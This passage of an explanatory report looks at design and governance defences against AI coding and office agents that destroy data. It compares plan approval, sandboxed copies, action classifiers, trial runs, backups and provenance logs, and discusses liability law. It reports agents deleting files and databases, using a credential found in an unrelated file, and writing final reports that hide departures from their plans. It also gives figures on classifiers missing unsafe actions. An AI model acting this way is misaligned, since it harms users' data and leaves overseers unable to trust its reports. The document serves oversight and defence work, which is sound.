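Sabouri and colleagues had 16 people try both PISTA and an ordinary agent. They report that participants caught errors with PISTA that they would have missed in a review of the finished workbook, and felt that they shared ownership of the result. The researchers conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, not better review afterwards. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 16 people, especially since the study didn't compare PISTA with a better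 tool for reviewing finished work. Pausing can also cause approval fatigue, because an agent that makes forty such changes may stop forty times.

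## Which designs limit damage before an agent acts?

Reviewing a finished file doesn't help if the agent deleted something else while working. Plan approval and action classifiers are meant to catch such mistakes beforehand, but they miss many in published tests. Working on a copy, or keeping backups that the agent can't delete, limits the damage even when nobody anticipates the mistake. Both methods require more storage and setup, and neither can recall a sent email.

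### Agreeing on a plan first

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent first asks about anything unclear in the request, then shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps and must accept the plan before work starts. If the agent later needs a new plan, the user must approve that too.

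Planning together with the agent mainly prevents misunderstandings. Suppose a user asks for a Surface laptop charger, and the agent's plan begins with a search on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger, they can correct that step in seconds. Without the plan, they might notice the mistake only after the agent had bought the wrong charger.

The evidence that planning improves results is limited. In one study, twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour. Many edited plans to add their own preferences, though three were disappointed that the agent didn't follow their changes. Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, which is close to what a checkpoint offers. The study didn't measure whether approving plans prevented any damage.

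In a separate test on 162 questions, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a second model played a well-informed user. But this simulated user also helped during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from planning.

People don't always read a plan first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of writing with AI, 12 interviewees received both a plan and a draft. Four started with the plan, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan mostly for reference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Even so, Claude Code users often reject plans.

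Even a careful review of an agent's plan can't catch a fault that isn't in the plan. "Clear out the old mirror and rebuild it" would have sounded sensible to Craig, but the script was faulty, and his agent deleted 48,218 files.

Agents also depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report drifted back toward the plan. Someone who approves a plan and then reads only the report could therefore miss a large departure.

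### Working on a copy

A person can also let the agent work on a copy and merge the result after reading the diff. A Git branch separates the agent's commits from everyone else's, but the agent may still be working in the programmer's usual folder. A worktree gives the agent a separate folder. Neither stops the agent from running commands elsewhere on the computer, so preventing that requires a sandbox.

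SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a practice guide for coding with agents, recommends starting only when the tests pass and there are no uncommitted changes. Otherwise nobody can tell which faults the agent introduced. The guide also recommends committing after each verified unit of work rather than after each edit. For example, if an agent renames a function and then updates the 12 places that call it, going back to a point between those steps leaves a program that doesn't run. The advice is sensible, but SE-ML offers no measurements to support it.

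A copy takes some setup. A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so it usually lacks passwords, large data files and installed packages. The programmer has to copy these, reinstall them or link to the originals, but a link can let the agent change the originals.

In a hypothetical example, Ana keeps an online shop's program in one folder and gives the agent a worktree in another. Git doesn't track the shop's 40 GB of product photos. To save space, she adds a link to the worktree, called `photos`, which points to the original folder.

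| Command the agent runs in the worktree | What happens to the original photos |
|---|---|
| `rm -r photos` | Nothing, because the command removes only the link |
| `rm -r photos/*` | The command deletes them |
| `mogrify -resize 50% photos/*.jpg` | The command shrinks them permanently |

The last two commands appear to affect only the worktree, and the diff Ana reads before merging won't show the loss, because Git doesn't track the photos. Craig's Windows junctions caused the same problem on a larger scale.

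A script can protect files outside the copy by checking where each path really leads, including in every nested folder, and refusing to change anything that lies elsewhere. This check still misses hard links, which give one file two names. Deleting one name leaves the other intact, but editing the file in place changes it under both.

A sandbox that contains only the worktree is safer, because the agent can't follow Ana's link to files outside it. If the program needs the photos, she can make their folder read-only. She should also replace the passwords in the copied settings, because if they still open the live database, the agent can change real orders from inside its copy.

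### What Claude Code's classifier checks

Even with plans and copies, someone must still decide whether a particular command should run. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Auto mode, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. A classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. These removals make honest mistakes harder to catch. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the project's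 current Git status before commands that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
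| Actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the first stage alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss about one dangerous one. Adding the second stage would reduce the harmless actions blocked to about 40, but increase the dangerous actions missed to about two. That may be a reasonable trade for a session in a sandbox, but not for one connected to a live database.

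After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A wrong block usually means one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed set of changes, not authorizing a force-push, which can overwrite history that colleagues share. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

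### A harder test of Auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto mode on 128 requests whose limits were easy to overstep. In one, the user wants to cancel an old computing job for ticket 4812, but similar jobs for other tickets must keep running. Across all the requests, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
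|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

These rates show that the classifier does much worse when the user's wording is ambiguous. They are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Overall, agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely with Auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Anthropic has changed the classifier since this April test, so it may do better now.

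The 51 unreviewed edits are less worrying than the 64 unsafe actions that the classifier reviewed and allowed. In many of the unreviewed edits, the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored data, so it edited a file that listed the data. The test counted this as deletion, but on most real systems, editing a local list would delete nothing. Claude Code also saves a checkpoint before such edits, so a user who noticed a mistake could normally undo it. The 64 allowed actions were mostly shell commands, whose effects checkpoints usually don't capture.

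Anthropic also reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests by an outside company. Those tests used synthetic attacks, so they don't show how well it now catches honest mistakes.

### How does Cursor's Auto-review compare?

Cursor's classifier can read files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of `python script.py`, which is safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Claude Code's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text is in the tool calls. If the script was already in the project, the classifier normally has only the command.

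Cursor's Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. As in Auto mode, the agent gets an explanation and can try something safer. The user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. The 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only harmless actions that the classifier wrongly blocked. Cursor's figure also includes correct blocks, and it leaves out the many commands already covered by a sandbox or a list of approved commands.

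Gomes and McPeak describe a test set of 6,122 labeled actions from Cursor's own developers, plus invented dangerous cases, but they don't publish a miss rate. A classifier that blocked 4% of actions at random would produce the same headline figure. Cursor's design has an advantage for existing scripts, but no public evidence shows that it catches more mistakes.

### Running a command before deciding

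Reading a script may not be enough to predict its effects, because they depend on the files around it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program. The project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, which could be the build folder in one project and the source code and Git history in another.

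Their system, Caper, runs each shell command in a container, a kind of sandbox, and then decides whether to keep the result:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command with the network off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the files that changed, attempts to connect to the network and any reads of protected files, such as those that hold passwords.
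4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a careless approach causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks with a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and a harmless version of each.

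| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing a command's effects helped much more than predicting them. When the model only predicted what a command would do, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. Who made the decision also mattered. YoloFS relied on the agent to undo its own changes, but the agent never did so in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

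Caper's checks took a median of 3.2 seconds per command. Agents also gave up or stopped to ask more often, so they completed 48.6% of SABER's tasks safely, compared with 57.4% without any approval. A user who values finished work may mind that drop more than the delay.

These results probably overstate the benefit for accidental mistakes. Only 174 of SABER's tasks involve such mistakes, while the rest involve planted instructions or dangerous requests. Every dangerous tool in YoloFS-Ext hides the harm it does, whereas real Makefiles rarely delete source code. Auto mode also used an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own. But replacing Auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same checking model, lowered harm on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%. This is strong evidence that the difference in information caused the drop.

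Caper would help with a mistake like the one that erased Guillemot's home directory, if the snapshot covered everything the command could reach. It can't test a real payment or a change to a remote database, because the network is off during the trial. The trial can show the model that the command tried to connect, but not what the server would have done.

### Making deletion reversible

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted user files in "a handful" of cases where users had given it full access without a sandbox. The model tried to use the variable `$HOME` for a temporary folder and deleted the real home directory by mistake. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac to an `rm -rf` command. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* points out that this command bypasses the Trash.

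One remedy is to block `rm` and give the agent a command that moves files to the Trash instead. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro already block recursive deletes in their settings, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published. This requires little besides disk space, but a Python script can still delete a folder without calling `rm`, and the Trash doesn't keep the old contents of a file that the agent overwrites. An agent that needs to free up space may also empty the Trash.

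Online services can instead hide deleted data at once and erase it only after a waiting period, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The right length depends on how soon someone will notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay expires at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff return on Monday. A seven-day delay would cover the weekend, but customers might have to pay for the storage, and personal data that someone wanted erased would remain for longer.

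### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The safest arrangement is for a separate system to collect the copies using its own password, which is never stored where the agent works. If the agent's computer has to send the copies, its credentials should let it add new ones but not change or delete old ones. Some storage services can also lock a copy so that nobody can delete it for a fixed period.

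This protection doesn't depend on anyone predicting how the agent will fail, so it would cover a badly written script, a link out of a worktree or an unexpected request to a hosting company. But restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day's work, and a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work at all. SE-ML advises testing recovery periodically, and the lost season of *The Challenge Sverige* suggests why such tests matter.

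Backups also expire. If nightly backups are kept for 30 days and nobody notices for five weeks that an agent's edit broke the `payload` field, every remaining backup will contain the fault. Keeping one copy per month for a year would preserve a good version for little extra storage, though someone would still have to find the fault and merge the correction into newer work.

### Asking only about actions that can't be undone

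A harness can set permissions based on how hard an action is to reverse. The agent reads freely, makes recoverable edits that the harness logs, and asks before doing anything irreversible. Since irreversible actions are rare in most work, people would see few prompts and might read them more carefully.

Magentic-UI's developers set when the agent needs a user's approval by labelling each kind of action as never, possibly or always irreversible. Scrolling a page needs no approval, while uploading a file always does. The effect of clicking a button depends on the button, so a model determines whether approval is needed. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

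The students in *Assistant or Actor?* likewise wanted approval most for the email. Some of Anthropic's customers also set limits based on an action's consequences. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who stopped Auto mode from approving messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

A label doesn't always show whether an action is reversible. Deleting `notes.md`, for example, is permanent unless someone has committed the file. The harness therefore needs to check for a saved copy before it treats an edit or deletion as recoverable. Anthropic's check of the Git status partly does this.

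Even read access can lead to damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Letting an agent read files freely is safer if powerful credentials are stored elsewhere.

Permission settings also can't enforce many rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written as instructions for Claude Code. By its strict standard, only 4.4% had a matching built-in control. A setting can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

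### Training models not to destroy data

Developers can also train the model to be more careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives results from a test of destructive actions on production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. This improvement adds no prompts or waiting time for users. But if a company's agents faced 1,000 such situations, a 0.8% failure rate would still mean eight destructive actions.

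Models can also make ordinary programming mistakes without being reckless. Anthropic reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8, but that model erased Guillemot's home directory by reusing a variable name.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-5.6 both have a section on avoiding accidental data destruction, but GPT-5.6 later deleted home directories. According to eWeek, the GPT-5.6 card also warned that the model might assume an action was allowed unless someone had prohibited it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

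### Matching designs to failures

For someone working alone, a sandboxed copy and a backup outside the agent's reach are the best first steps, because neither relies on a person or a model to recognize a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended isolated environments for people who use the classifier. Someone whose agent sends emails or makes payments needs to confirm those actions more than they need copies. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above and how each design works, not results of a single test.

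| Design | Agent misunderstands the request | Command destroys more than intended | Silent corruption | Unwanted email or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Good, if the plan shows the misunderstanding | Weak | Weak | Partial, if the plan mentions it |
| Work on a copy | Good, if someone reviews the result before merging | Good, unless a link or password leads out | Partial, if someone reads the diff | None, unless the sandbox blocks the network |
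| Action classifier | Partial | Partial, weakest for existing scripts | Weak | Partial |
| Trial run, as in Caper | Partial | Good for local files | Weak | Good at stopping it while the network is off |
| Trash or delayed deletion | Partial, for deletions only | Partial, if the command uses it | None | None |
| Backup out of reach | Good for lost data | Good | Partial, if a good copy still exists | None |
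| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Partial | Partial, if the harness recognizes the danger | None | Good, if the person reads the prompt |
| Training | Partial | Partial | Unknown | Unknown |

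## Who answers for changes an agent has made?

The person or organization that deploys an agent usually answers for its changes, because an agent can't own money or appear in court. Settling a particular case means finding out who made the change, who approved it and who bears the loss.

In the rename example, the party that made the change, the party that approved it and the party that bore the loss can all be different. An agent changed `payload` to `payload_config`. The programmer may have approved the edit, or in Auto mode nobody did. The loss fell on the company whose server stopped receiving the field, although it never used an agent. A provenance record, a log of who or what changed a file, when and on what instruction, helps establish who made the change and who approved it. Contracts and the law decide who must bear the loss.

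### Who made the change?

Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line and who its author was. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the line. A label such as Aider's "(aider)" helps, but it is weak evidence because anyone can set a commit's author name to any text. The label also doesn't record what the user asked for.

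The company Entire sells a fuller record. According to Tech Stackups, former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke founded it, and it launched in February 2026 with $60 million in funding. Its open-source tool records coding sessions as they happen. When the user or the agent commits, the tool adds a label such as `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7` to the commit message and saves the session log on a separate Git branch. According to Scarlett (2026), writing on Entire's site, the saved record includes the agent's transcript, the developer's prompts and a line-by-line breakdown of agent and human work.

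A colleague who found the broken `payload_config` line could follow the label to the session and see that the prompt was only to rename `load` to `load_config`. The colleague would then know that the agent had gone beyond the request.

Entire's *Checkpoints* also documents several ways for the link to break or mislead:

- GitLab's squash merge, which combines several commits into one, drops the label by default.
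- If the tool can't reach the separate repository where a company keeps its logs, it prints a warning and lets the code go out anyway.
- When outside contributors work from their own copy of a project, their logs stay with that copy.
- A developer can attach a session to the latest commit by hand. This rescues missing records, but it proves only that someone thought the session belonged there.

The tool can also have a model summarize each session. Since agents often misreport their own work, an investigator should read the log instead.

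### One example record

Cursor has proposed a common format for such records, so that any tool can read them. This invented record follows the draft, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), and describes the faulty rename:

```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "3b0f6c52-8a41-4d7e-9c15-7e2d90a4f1b8",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T10:14:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "9c41e7d" },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "2.1" },
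  "files": [{
    "path": "orders/send.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 42, "end_line": 42 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The record attributes line 42 of `orders/send.py`, as it stood in commit 9c41e7d, to an AI model. It also gives the tool and the time, and could include a link to the conversation. If the tool wrote the record correctly and nobody has altered it, the record is enough to answer the first question.

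The format can't be used to answer the second question, because it has no field for the person who gave the instruction or approved the result. Cursor also excludes code quality and legal ownership from the format's aims. The format has no field for a digital signature, so anyone who can edit the record can change "ai" to "human". A record may include a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the lines, but the kind in Cursor's example helps tools find code that has moved and isn't designed to resist forgery.

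Deletions are a larger gap. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but a record identifies contributions by line numbers in the saved version, where deleted lines have none. If an agent removed the `coupons` folder, there would be no lines to attribute. Most of the accidents reported in the news were deletions, so this format would have recorded little about them.

Whether a script's changes are recorded depends on the tool. Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after a script runs but doesn't prescribe a method. If a tool skipped that comparison and the agent did the rename with a shell command, the record above might not exist. The format also covers only code under version control, so it wouldn't help with an agent's edits to a Word contract.

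### Who approved it?

An approval log should record a name and a time, but even these can mislead. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, where permission to edit files lasts for one session but permission to run a shell command can last indefinitely for a project. A person who approves a command in March may therefore be authorizing its use in September. If that command then deletes something, investigators need to know whether someone approved it that day, an old rule covered it or a classifier let it through.

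IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The log should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. This would stop an agent's edits from appearing under the name of whoever was logged in.

It also recommends tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Someone who approves a forty-line command in one second has almost certainly not reviewed it. It would be unfair to put all the blame on that person, though. An employer who sends someone 300 prompts a day has chosen a process that makes careful review impossible.

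Logs of a model's reasoning are weaker evidence than logs of its actions. IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

### Undo can destroy the evidence

Suppose the agent breaks the `payload` field at 10:14. The programmer notices at 10:40 and restores both the files and the conversation. At three o'clock the other company asks why 26 minutes of orders are missing. The files are now correct, and the restored conversation no longer includes the faulty prompt. Restoring quickly limited the damage but may have removed the best evidence of its cause.

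In *Checkpoints Are Recovery, Not History*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, Bob (2026) calls a system whose only durable record is hidden snapshots "amnesia with an undo button". The post offers no measurements, but the way the products work supports the point.

| Tool | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | File copies, about 30 days after the last one | The conversation, if the user restores only the files |
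| Copilot CLI | Every snapshot after the chosen point, immediately | Earlier snapshots |
| Kiro CLI | Its hidden Git history, when the session ends | The project's own Git history |
| Aider | The last commit, after `/undo` | Normally the removed commit, for some weeks, if someone knows how to find it |
| Replit | Later code changes, from the current version | Later checkpoints, so the user can roll forward |
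| Entire | Nothing from saved logs, in normal use | Logs of committed sessions, on a separate branch |

None of these companies clearly promises to keep the full transcript after a user rewinds the conversation. Anthropic says the original messages stay in the transcript when a user summarizes part of a conversation, but it makes no such promise about rewinding. Its `/branch` command continues the conversation in a copy and leaves the original session intact, so someone who may need the evidence later can branch before rewinding. Users can also keep the file copies longer by changing the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting.

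Entire describes rewinding in its usual mode as "non-destructive", although Tech Stackups tried the feature and found it "more nuanced than the docs suggest". The timing of saves may matter more, because the tool saves a session permanently only when someone commits, and people are least likely to commit the attempts that went wrong. If an agent ruined a file and the user restored it without committing, there might be no permanent record of the mistake.

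A programmer can keep both the evidence and the benefit of undo by doing four things in order:

1. Commit the damaged files to a separate branch, or copy them elsewhere.
2. Save the conversation.
3. Restore the working files.
4. Write down who restored them, when and why.

This takes a few minutes, which is reasonable after a serious fault but not after every bad edit. A company can automate it by sending each tool call to a log on another machine, using credentials that can add entries but not delete them. IMDA recommends audit trails that don't let anyone delete an agent's failures. One of its case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that keeps such a log of every step by its payroll agent, including actions the system blocked.

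Permanent logs also create a risk, because transcripts can contain passwords and customers' personal data. A company has to limit who can read them and decide when to erase them. Entire lets customers keep logs in a separate private repository, which helps limit access.

### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has rules on reversal and logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output and stop the system.

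If a system rejects a loan application, for example, a bank employee must be able to overturn the decision. This differs from restoring a checkpoint because the article doesn't require the bank to undo everything that followed from the rejection, and the applicant may already have lost the house.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Claude Code keeps its file copies for 30 days by default, so a company that relied on them as its log would fall far short of the six-month minimum.

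Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. The article sets no minimum contents for other high-risk systems, so their logs might comply without naming whoever approved a change.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

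Many office agents will fall outside them even then, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. Renaming a function or correcting page numbers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but ranking job applicants is, and an agent can do that in the same spreadsheet program it uses for a travel budget. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become responsible for the provider's duties. An office manager who asks an agent to sort 200 applications from best to worst may therefore create legal duties that nobody in the company has planned for.

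### How does Singapore's guidance treat reversibility?

Singapore's framework covers office agents more directly because it applies to agents in general. It is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA tells organizations to specify each outside supplier's duties in their contracts, and to reconsider a project if the contract leaves gaps.

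The framework treats reversibility as one factor in an agent's risk. It notes that a change such as a sale may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations to others. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions.

IMDA's example is Dayos, a company that sells business automation and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

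| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, after the person who asked confirms |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | An engineer approves the agent's proposal |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | People only |

For the first group, a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but access requests don't seem to be. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to salary records, an administrator can withdraw it in seconds, but the employee may already have read the records. An audit two weeks later would find the mistake too late to prevent that.

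### Who bears the loss?

When work is faulty, a customer normally goes first to the business that sold it, whatever tools that business used. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report on welfare compliance to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay the final installment. The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model.

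A model had generated the text containing the errors, and there is no sign that an agent edited the files. Deloitte answered to the client because it had sold the report, and the same would be true if an agent had inserted the false references while tidying the footnotes. The refund doesn't show who inside the firm should have checked the references, but an approval log could.

Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies supply parts of one system. In the PocketOS case, Crane put much of the blame on Railway's API and tokens. Railway titled its published account *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, which placed the danger on the customer's side. Each party controlled something that could have prevented the loss. The defenses in this table are arguments each party could make, not quotations.

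| Party | What it controlled | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The token, where it was stored, and extra backups | It didn't know the token could delete a database |
| Cursor | The harness and its built-in instructions | The agent used a valid token on another company's service |
| Anthropic | The model | Another company built the harness and set its permissions |
| Railway | The token's powers and the lack of a delay | The request was valid and came from the customer's account |

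Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily, since it was able to add a delay to such deletions soon afterwards. The delay also protects every other customer from the same mistake. That is a good reason to expect hosts to provide one, but it doesn't make Railway legally liable. PocketOS still had to help its customers first, because the rental companies dealt with PocketOS, not its suppliers.

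Contracts can leave most of the loss with the user. Terms of service for business software commonly exclude compensation for lost data and profits, and limit any other compensation to the fees paid over a set period. Suppose a small firm pays €40 a month for a coding agent under a contract that limits compensation to twelve months' fees. If the agent causes €30,000 of damage, the firm can recover at most €480 under that contract, even if the supplier was at fault. The firm should compare its suppliers' limits before giving an agent access to live data. It may find that a backup costs less than insurance to cover the difference.

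Private users in the EU will also be able to seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Individuals can claim for defects that destroy or corrupt their data, but not data they use for professional purposes. Someone whose family photos an agent deleted might have a claim, but PocketOS would not. According to the directive's introduction, people who can recover their data at no cost, for instance from a backup, haven't necessarily suffered a loss. A working undo can therefore reduce what a supplier owes.

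### Should rollback be a shared service?

So far each company decides for itself whether an agent's actions can be reversed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating rollbacks as infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents. A rollback system would include a way to void or undo an action and a way for people to request it. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts.

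Chan and colleagues describe three cases in which agents' actions could be undone. A user could reverse something an agent did by mistake or under an attacker's control. The operator of a channel between agents could unsend a message that was spreading malicious instructions. Two people could also let their agents trade on the condition that the sale is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

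They also propose linking agents to a verified person or company, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only to someone with a legal right to know. This would help a business that received a false order from an unknown agent find out whom to ask for a refund.

Rollback has an advantage over identity systems because a company can use it for its own agents immediately, even if nobody else adopts it. Identity systems depend on other parties recognizing the identity.

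Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rollbacks have limits. Nobody can undo a physical injury, so such cases need prevention or compensation. Reviewing rollback requests costs money. Businesses may also resist rollbacks, because a shop can't easily plan its stock if it can't predict how many orders customers will reverse. Governments could require rollbacks where the benefits are large enough, much as US law already gives consumers a right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

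The other limit is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that developers might put less effort into oversight and users might monitor their agents less, while the rollback operator bears the cost. This resembles Teitelman's worry about sloppy habits, but with a financial cause. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms, such as making the user pay part of each claim.

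Suppose checking an agent's order costs a user €10 of time and prevents a 2% chance of a mistake that costs €1,000 to reverse. The check avoids an average of €20 in reversal costs, so it is worth doing. But if the rollback operator pays the full €1,000, the user saves €10 by skipping the check. If the user pays a share *s* of the reversal cost, skipping the check still saves €10 but adds an expected cost of €20 × *s*. The user therefore has a financial reason to check only if *s* is more than one half.

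A share that high would also penalize users who checked carefully and still missed a well-hidden fault. Chan and colleagues ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable an agent is, which would put some of the pressure on its developer. They don't claim to settle who should be liable, and note that linking an agent to a person doesn't by itself determine how to divide responsibility for its actions.
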